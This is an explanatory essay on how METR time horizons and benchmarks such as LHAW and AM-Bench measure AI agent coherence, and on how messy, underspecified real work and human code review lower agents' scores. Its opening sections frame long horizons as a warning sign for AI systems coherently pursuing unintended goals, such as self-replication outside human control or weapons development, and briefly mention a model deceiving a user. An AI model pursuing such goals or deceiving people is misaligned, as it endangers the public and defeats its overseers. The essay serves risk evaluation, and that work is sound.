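# Clean benchmark tasks and messy real work as measures of AI agent coherence

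## What do a time horizon and coherence mean, and why compare them?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands, reading the output and choosing its next step until it finishes or gives up. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of checking the results. The best-known measure from these tests is a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025.

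People who study catastrophic risk care about how long a task an AI system can complete because training may leave the system with a goal that its developers and users did not intend. If the system acts on that goal for a minute and then drops it, or gives up at the first obstacle, the damage will usually be limited. The worst harms take long projects. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give the development of biological or nuclear weapons and self-replication outside human control as examples. On this argument, an unintended goal becomes dangerous once a system can pursue it coherently for long enough, so the time horizon looks like an early warning.

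### Coherence

Coherence means keeping many actions directed at one goal over a long period, through setbacks and changes of plan. Misaligned pursuit is sustained action by an AI towards a goal its developers and users did not intend. It requires both coherence and a bad goal, and either can exist without the other. An agent that spends a week moving a company's records to a new database, and handles every problem that comes up, is highly coherent and harmless. A model that deceives a user in one reply and does nothing further with the deception has not shown coherence.

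Skill at single steps differs from coherence. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. It would finish more often if it made fewer mistakes at each step, or if it noticed its mistakes and recovered from them. The second ability is much closer to what people mean by coherence.

METR did have something like this in mind. In Filan's interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, says the work was motivated by a puzzle. Models could solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet they failed at slightly harder versions of booking a flight. Most benchmarks rank questions by how few people can answer them. METR instead times people who already have the relevant expertise, hoping to factor out that expertise and get "closer to something like agency". Rein thinks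 these times should correlate with the number of actions a task requires, though he calls this intuition "mushy" and does not want to over-claim.

Expertise is not fully factored out, as one of Rein's own examples shows. One long task in METR's set is to break a modified version of an old cryptographic hash function, which Rein says depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. Passing it shows that a model has learned the literature on attacks, but perhaps not much about whether it can stay coherent over many steps.

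The original paper also contains a little direct evidence on coherence. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, the "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in December 2024. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of its runs and o1 in only 2, but GPT-4 abandoned the task too early in 8 runs and o1 in 16. The samples are small and o1 was failing on harder tasks, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that "coherence" covers several abilities that need not improve together.

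### How METR builds a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples.

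METR first has skilled people do the tasks. It collected more than 800 human attempts, 2,529 hours in total, from professionals with about five years' experience on average, who knew the field but had no prior knowledge of the particular project. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves. The agent then attempts each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer decides whether each attempt reached the threshold for success. Last, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

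p(success) = σ( β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve, with h and β fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), which is one half. With logarithms to base 2, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fall by β each time the task doubles in length.

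One example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Suppose that its 80% horizon, the same measure at 80% success, is 70 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% figure. The ratio was also about a tenth for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

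Task length doubles 3.36 times between 70 minutes and 12 hours, while the odds of success fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%). The log-odds therefore fall by ln 4, or 1.39, which gives β ≈ 1.39 / 3.36 ≈ 0.41 per doubling. A 40-hour task, a working week, is 1.74 doublings past the 12-hour horizon, so its log-odds are about −0.72 and the predicted success rate is 33%.

The table compares this curve with a cruder model, in which the agent has the same risk of making a fatal mistake for each hour of human work in the task. Both give a 50% chance of success at 12 hours.

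| Task length (human time) | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% | under 0.01% |

The logistic curve is much flatter than the curve for an agent that lost track of its task at a constant rate, which would almost never fail a fifteen-minute task and almost never finish a month-long one. One likely reason is that, as Kwa and colleagues report, tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. A 33% success rate at 40 hours could then mean that the agent nearly always completes a third of week-long tasks and fails the rest, rather than that it has a one-in-three chance on each. The difference matters to anyone worried about agents pursuing misaligned goals,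 but the horizon alone doesn't show which is the case. The 33% is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in the original suite took thirty hours.

### What a horizon is not

Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, thought readers were drawing conclusions the evidence did not support, and in January 2026 he published a note for METR on the paper's limitations. He first explained that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The most common misreading is that it is the length of time an AI can work independently. When agents solve a task, they are usually much faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not show that any agent held a goal for 12 hours.

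The figure also does not apply to all kinds of work. Kwa notes that METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the "true" value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the slope in the worked example stays fixed, the predicted success rate on a 40-hour task is 22% at the low end of that interval and 57% at the high end.

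Choices in the analysis also affect the estimated horizons. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human timings, which METR treats as exactly known. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

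The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, because if METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long but the slope of the trend would hardly change. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bend the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Kwa reports a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the estimates could make the speed-up in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

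Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lee's figures put GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so the easier stretch falls mostly between those dates, and the correction does not obviously reduce the gains since then.

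### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to measuring time horizons at a 50% success rate. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responds to the alarm that followed METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026 with a horizon of about sixteen hours. Marcus argues that the central problem with generative AI has been reliability, and that a graph based on succeeding only half the time does not address it. Some observers said the model had exhausted METR's tasks, but Marcus replies that this is true only at 50%, and that plenty of room for improvement remains at 80% or 95%.

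Marcus grants that METR publishes an 80% series with the same general shape and much lower values. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons and doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons. So Marcus is right that the higher success threshold gives much shorter horizons, but the choice of threshold made almost no difference to the measured growth. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. Kwa explains in a note for METR that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom of the success range separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore have a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon. This may be part of why Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon, as The Decoder observed, was about the same as that of older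 models.

Horizons at much higher success rates cannot yet be measured reliably. The curve in the worked example would give a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, but that figure is not credible. Kwa estimates that a real measurement would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far less than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. Humans also fell far short of the perfect record that readers tend to imagine. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than the single steps, though Kwa says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty.

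The right success threshold for the risk argument depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If a failed attempt exposes the system and its operators shut it down, 50% is far too lenient. If the system can try again unnoticed, a success rate well below 50% might be enough.

### Where horizons stand in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues measured 50% time horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Lee gives later figures of 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. That is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so the ratio of ten in the worked example does not hold for every model.

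METR published new results on 20 November 2026 under a title that fairly describes the situation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. It reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker on work that requires judgement. It also gives a doubling time of four months on the earlier plot, compared with about seven in the 2025 paper. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so Cunningham's worry about untimed long tasks probably applies more strongly to them.

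Some of the larger time horizons people cite are projections. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that shows the most powerful available models with time horizons of 30 to 40 hours, close to a working week. Todd derived these estimates from Anthropic's internal index of model capability and did not time any agent on week-long tasks.

### Level, growth and relevance

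Disputes about time horizons tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether horizons misstate the level of real ability. A model with a 12-hour horizon might not be able to do half of the 12-hour jobs that an employer would give it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks that people are likely to read too much into even the 80% figures, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human times came from a small and biased sample of people.

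Another question is whether time horizons misstate how fast AI ability is growing. A measure that is wrong by a constant factor still gives the right doubling time, so Kwa and colleagues say the trend would matter even if every absolute value were off by a factor of ten. That argument fails if real-world ability grows more slowly than benchmark ability, and Naam argues that it does, based on data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google.

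The remaining question is whether horizons measure the ability an AI would need to pursue a misaligned goal, and answering the other two would not settle it. METR's tasks are self-contained, and someone else sets the goal. Kwa points out that none of them involves repeated exchanges with a person, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean three years of work with a manager's feedback or without it. A system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it would have no manager to ask. It would also have no reason to make its work tidy enough for an employer to accept, so the same horizon could overstate its value as a worker and understate the danger it poses.

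## How do benchmark tasks differ from real work, and does the difference lower scores?

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that METR's tasks differ from real work in five systematic ways. A program scores every task, so answers must take a form it can check, which leaves little room for judgement about what would be useful. No task includes other agents for the model to coordinate or compete with. Few tasks require the model to economise on a scarce resource. Few can be ruined by a single mistake, as a game of chess can, partly because human timings for such tasks would have cost more to collect. Finally, the surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them, whereas customers keep using a live website while someone repairs it.

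To see whether differences like these lower scores, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness factors", which are properties they expected to be common in real work and to affect how well AI agents do. Some of the examples below are theirs, and the rest are added here as illustrations.

| Factor | Example of a task that has it |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | Fix a bug that a real user reported, with nothing simplified |
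| Limited resource | Find a setting with only ten queries to a checker |
| Not easily reset | Work on a database with no copy of its starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | Send emails to customers who cannot un-read them |
| Dynamic environment | Trade in a market whose prices keep moving |
| Difficult counterfactuals | Speed up a computing system that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons |
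| Not purely automatic scoring | Write a report that a person will mark |
| Implicit requirements | Train a "good small model", where one that needs a minute per word would meet the stated targets and be useless |
| Scoring not fully explained | Trade speed against accuracy without knowing their weights |
| Weaknesses exploited | Defend a server against an attacker |
| No means of checking | Answer a research question with no test to run |
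| Real-time coordination | Manage several training runs at once |
| Self-modification | Build a new tool for one's own use |
| Self-improvement | Produce training data that makes oneself better at many tasks |
| Information seeking | Probe an unfamiliar system to learn how it behaves |
| Novel situation | Write a program without a standard operation such as division |

Two contractors and a researcher judged which factors each task had, and the task's messiness score is the number of factors. This gives every factor the same weight, and it can count one inconvenience several times. For example, a limit of ten guesses can count as three factors, because guesses are a limited resource, a wasted guess is irreversible, and the agent cannot reset the counter.

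The tasks longer than the single steps had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper, which is fairly ordinary professional work, would score between 9 and 15.

### What the regression can and can't support

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so a plain comparison of success rates would mix up the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues therefore used what they call the excess success rate, which is the models' success rate on a task minus the rate that the logistic curve predicts from the task's length. If the curve predicts 60% and the models achieve 45%, the excess is −15 percentage points.

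In a regression on the 97 tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of the suite, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict (b = −0.081). Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² = 0.251).

It is unclear which units the regression plot uses. Its caption defines the excess as a difference, as above, but elsewhere in the paper Kwa and colleagues divide that difference by the predicted rate. If the predicted rate is 50%, one extra factor lowers success to 42% under the first definition and 46% under the second. The first is more likely to be right because it comes from the plot's own caption, but the choice greatly affects any conclusions about messier work.

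Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length and average messiness. The table shows three ways to extend the slope to messier tasks of the same length. The last column assumes that each additional messiness factor lowers the log-odds of success by 0.32, which matches a fall of 8.1 percentage points near 50% and keeps the predicted success rate between 0 and 100%.

| Messiness score | Slope as a difference | Slope as a ratio | Slope in log-odds |
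|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (average) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 (highest in the suite) | 11% | 31% | 17% |
| 9 (low end for a research paper) | 3% | 27% | 13% |
| 15 (high end) | −46% | 2% | 2% |

A success rate of −46% is impossible, so the relationship can't stay linear, but no task scores above 8, so the data don't show where it changes. Kwa and colleagues offer the line only as a rough way to express the size of the effect. They also warn that they chose factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. That choice probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is, and it should make the slope less reliable for models released much earlier or later.

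The researchers did change the messiness of one task directly, and the messier version raised a model's score instead of lowering it. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of documents "according to the AR report". For the messier version, they replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. One task is little evidence, but it shows that a change can make work harder for people while removing a source of error for a model.

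### Should the messier half have been the headline?

METR's 2025 paper also charts results separately for the messier and less messy halves of its tasks, and by Witkin's reading no model scored above 30% on the messier half. Since METR's own researchers present messiness as one reason real tasks are harder, Witkin argues that this chart "ought to be considered METR's topline result". He adds that the benchmark would have had much less influence if METR had led with that chart.

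He is right that the headline horizon describes unusually clean work. But the 30% figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness. The messier tasks are also longer, and the suite has very few tasks that are both short and messy, so models would do worse on the messier half even if messiness had no effect. The figure is also an upper limit only for models from early 2025 and before, whose horizons were under two hours, so it gives no estimate for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

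Kwa and colleagues reply that performance improved at a similar rate in both halves. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. The best models must therefore have reached at least 40% on the shorter messy tasks, which supports the suspicion that length explains part of Witkin's 30%.

This is good evidence that progress was not confined to the cleanest tasks, but much weaker evidence that progress in real work kept pace. The average messiness score is 3.2 and the maximum is 8, so most of the "messier half" is still clean compared with writing a research paper. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues claim only that performance on the messier half was not obviously improving more slowly. The comparison also begins in 2023, because earlier models failed all of these tasks.

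Equal gains in percentage points also don't guarantee equal growth in horizons. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 30% to 70% multiplies them by about five. If the messier half of the tasks had made the first gain and the other half the second, the messier half would have been catching up. With different starting points, it could have been falling behind.

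Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic because many of the answers were already public. About 34% of the full HCAST set has public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks that METR used. He found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another 10 of tasks that were public without their solutions. A model that has seen a solution in training may pass a long task by recalling it, which would be poor evidence that it can keep a long project on course. Witkin showed that models could have seen solutions, but not that they had memorised them, so it's unclear how often this happened.

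Witkin is more worried about the human timings. The HCAST team recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks, and he calculates that METR ended up with about three successful attempts per task. The team also paid people by the hour, which he says rewarded slow work and would make the tasks look longer than they are. But it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, and Kwa and colleagues believe the scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. It is hard to tell which incentive was stronger.

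### What else makes a task hard?

Messiness explains only a quarter of the variation in success that task length leaves unexplained, and luck doesn't seem to explain much of the rest. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data, looking at sets of runs in which one AI attempted the same task several times. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted success curve, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets. The actual figure was 83%. So a model that succeeds 33% of the time on tasks of a given length is probably solving roughly the same third of them each time.

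The same tasks also tend to be unexpectedly hard for different models. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.38 between models' excess success rates, which suggests common causes.

In 2026, a researcher searched METR's data for task features other than length that affect how well AI agents do, and found almost none. GPT-5.4 entered the environment of each longer task and graded it on about 25 factors, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score, undo its mistakes or succeed with known methods. The researcher then compared the grades with how much better or worse four recent models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) did than task length predicted. The three factors picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them the opposite of what was expected. Among the others, only the factor for tasks solvable with known approaches was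 statistically significant, barely and on just one of three measures.

The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and attributes the null result mostly to the suite's narrow range and to vaguely defined factors. That seems reasonable, because all the tasks are automatically scored software problems, and an analysis of them cannot show much about work that no program could score. But the null result is also a reason for caution about the earlier regression, because several of the new factors resemble METR's and the models were newer. Kwa and colleagues had predicted that their adjustments would work less well on newer models.

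METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found large differences between kinds of work. Science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks all gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Poor tools may explain part of the gap. In one of the computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures its creators examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where the agent reads a page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it.

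By comparison, messiness had a modest effect within METR's suite. METR estimates that the log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 on average each time task length doubles. If each messiness factor lowers the log-odds by 0.32, adding one factor reduces success about as much as making the task 45% longer, and the horizon for a task with the top messiness score of 8 would be about one-sixth of that for an average task. This rough conversion suggests that a change of domain can matter far more than messiness does within the range METR could test.

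Progress was slowest in self-driving, where the measure doubled about every 20 months. Self-driving is also the only domain for which METR used data from outside benchmarks. One domain is not enough to show that real-world performance generally improves more slowly than benchmark performance, especially since driving has little in common with office work. But METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. It does not know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

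A time horizon may not make sense for some kinds of work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, so METR declined to give a horizon for video. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

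Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis assumes that METR's tasks are representative, so it can't show how closely they resemble real ones. It does give better predictions than METR's method for tasks left out of the fitting. But it may not apply to much longer tasks. Over most of the present range, difficulty has a fairly steady relation to human time, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect that relation to hold for tasks that take several weeks.

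### Taking information away

Two tasks can always differ in ways that nobody noticed, so a more direct test is to take a task that agents can do, remove part of the instructions and run it again. The task is then underspecified, meaning that its instructions omit information needed to do it correctly. This isolates one kind of messiness that is very common in instructions from managers and clients.

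Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks in three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates jobs in a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real bug reports and feature requests from programming projects. A language model identified pieces of information in each prompt, such as a deadline or the location of a file, and deleted one or two. Four or five models, depending on the benchmark, then attempted the resulting 285 variants, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The user was another language model, which knew the original task and answered only questions about the missing information.

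Pu and colleagues tested four models on all three benchmarks, and the table covers all but Gemini 3 Pro. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed, so these figures are higher than single-attempt success rates would be.

| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
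| MCP-Atlas: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany: Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

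Claude Opus 4.5's score on MCP-Atlas fell from 100% to 47%, then recovered to 78% when it could ask questions. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 100% to 46% and recovered to 72% or 77%, as two tables in the paper give different figures.

These drops overstate how much vague instructions lower scores in general. Pu and colleagues ran agents on the variants before choosing which to keep, and the agents had failed every time on half of those kept from MCP-Atlas. They had also kept only tasks that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could pass when fully specified, which explains the three perfect starting scores. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not used to select tasks, so the selection did not set their starting scores, but their scores also fell by about half. On the other two benchmarks, several variants came from the same task, so the columns do not compare exactly the same mix of tasks.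 GPT-5.2's rise from 88% to 91% is probably not a real improvement.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more even design, with seven versions of each of 48 adapted tasks, including setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. One version had full instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) were either ambiguous or missing. The study tested two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls. With three attempts per combination, there were 20,160 runs.

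To succeed, an agent had to complete the task and obey its constraints. Although no one answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions.

| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Success | Estimated success if questions were answered |
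|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77% | 99% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 26% | 94% | 25% | 32% |
| Missing goal | 14% | 93% | 12.5% | 37% |
| Ambiguous context | 30% | 92% | 28% | 34% |
| Missing context | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72% | 47% | 34% | 37% |
| Missing constraints | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Across the six incomplete versions, agents succeeded about 20% of the time on average. Answers to their questions would have raised that to about 29%, closing less than a sixth of the gap to the success rate with full instructions.

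The zero at the bottom will probably get more attention than it deserves, because Huang and colleagues judged those runs by the original constraints, which the agents had never seen. A person would also be likely to break a rule that nobody had mentioned. Similarly, when the goal was missing, they counted an agent that sensibly stopped to ask as having failed. The scores measure how often an agent happens to do what a user had in mind but didn't fully explain, which matters a great deal to that user. They are weaker evidence about whether the agent could have pursued a goal that it knew.

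The comparison between systems is harder to dismiss, because all of them faced the same gaps in the instructions. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest averages across the incomplete versions, 17% and 14%. The smaller DeepSeek model averaged 25% on the incomplete versions. So a ranking from clean tasks may not hold even when the only change is less complete instructions.

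Related studies try to make the requests themselves more realistic. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, rewrites the issues in SWE-bench, an older coding benchmark of the same type as SWE-Bench Pro, as user requests. *RealSWE* (2026) draws on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version, and 731 from SWE-Bench Pro. It ran into a limit that applies to all such experiments. If the best model can't solve a task from the original description, a vaguer request can't lower its score. The method therefore works best on tasks agents can already manage, and it can't show how vagueness affects the longest and hardest projects.

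Rewriting a single request also leaves out how people work over a session. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) found that real users mix and switch between types of task, but benchmarks that build each task from a single issue don't capture this. To imitate real sessions, the researchers split issues with known solutions into sequences of requests. Agents may then have to keep track of a project while the person directing it changes what they want.

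### Noticing a gap and filling it

An agent can fail on an incomplete task because it didn't notice that something was missing, or because it noticed but couldn't find the answer. The experiments only partly distinguish these two causes, since an agent that notices a gap may search or guess instead of asking.

Agents finished 78% of the AM-Bench tasks that left out constraints on what they were allowed to do. Answering their questions would have added only three points, so few agents seem to have noticed that anything was missing. By contrast, when the context was missing or ambiguous, agents used about 62% more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than with full instructions and still mostly failed. Huang and colleagues suggest that they were searching through possible data sources. If so, the agents had realised that they needed something and kept working on it, but could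 not tell which answer was right.

Asking did not always solve the problem either. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 87% of its attempts but recovered less than a quarter of the lost success. Pu and colleagues had a language model judge the questions, and the most common fault was poor quality, often because the agent bundled several questions into one. Not asking was sometimes sensible. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and still passed 79% of the variants, presumably because the code often contained enough clues.

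Vague information may be harder for agents to notice than absent information. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a plain omission gave them a chance to see the problem. The AM-Bench results are compatible with this, even though success was lower with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. Agents probably asked more often when the goal was missing, and did worse because nobody replied. The estimated benefit from answering questions was 24 points for a missing goal and only 7 for an ambiguous one, enough to reverse the order.

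How often an agent asks also depends on its set-up, so these rates are not a fixed limit on what models can do. In AM-Bench, agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 27% of incomplete tasks, compared with 9 to 11% in the other three, and the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Pu and colleagues changed the rate with a sentence or two in the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy, but it still kept about two-thirds of the benefit.

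## Does the work hold up when people judge it?

Even complete instructions leave out much of what makes work acceptable. Someone who asks for a new function in a program rarely says that it needs documentation or should follow the conventions of the surrounding code, because an experienced colleague would know. Automatic tests usually leave these things out too. A test runs the code and compares the output with an answer somebody wrote in advance, so it covers only the behaviour that person thought to encode. A human reviewer also reads the code, and may reject it because it would be hard to maintain or cause trouble later.

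Tests and reviewers check different things, though. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reproduces a function that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote for an open-source JavaScript library. The function should extract part of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that computers store as several units. The library's 26 tests for it include cases that someone skimming the code might not think to check, such as a starting position just past the end of a word. None of the tests checks whether the function has documentation.

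The reason a reviewer rejects an agent's work matters for the argument about risk. An agent that stops halfway, drifts to an easier problem or lets one part of the work contradict another has lost the goal, which is a failure of coherence. But an agent can also follow the goal as written to the end and still miss unstated standards or make an ordinary coding mistake. An employer would reject the work in all of these cases, so a rejection rate alone is weak evidence of how long an agent can hold a goal.

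### Code that passed its tests but needed repair

The text-cutting function came from a small study that METR ran in August 2025. The researchers chose 18 requests for fixes or new features from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each one alone. The agent submitted its solutions as pull requests, proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The people who originally did these tasks took between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. They also wrote tests, which the agent never saw.

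The agent passed all of those tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged.

| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
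| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR's staff estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the four pieces of code that had passed, so even working code left about a third of the job to do. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects.

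Four pull requests is also a very small sample. Even if maintainers would accept half of all code that passes, they would refuse four in a row one time in 16. Both projects have stricter standards than most software projects, and METR used a basic agent set-up, which it did not think showed the best Claude could do.

The study is more useful for separating the effect of scoring from the difficulty of the tasks. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour, so a 38% success rate on jobs averaging 1.3 hours is close to what we would expect. When a program did the scoring, these real jobs were not noticeably harder than METR's benchmark tasks. The success rate fell to zero only when people also judged the parts of the work that the program didn't score.

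Little of this looks like the agent losing track of its goal. Three of the four passing pull requests did what was requested but lacked things that these projects expect of every contributor. The agent could have learned those expectations from the surrounding code and public documentation, but nobody had listed them in the request. The inadequate tests are a less clear case because the agent's prompt did contain instructions about testing, so the agent may have neglected part of its assignment.

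### What maintainers would accept

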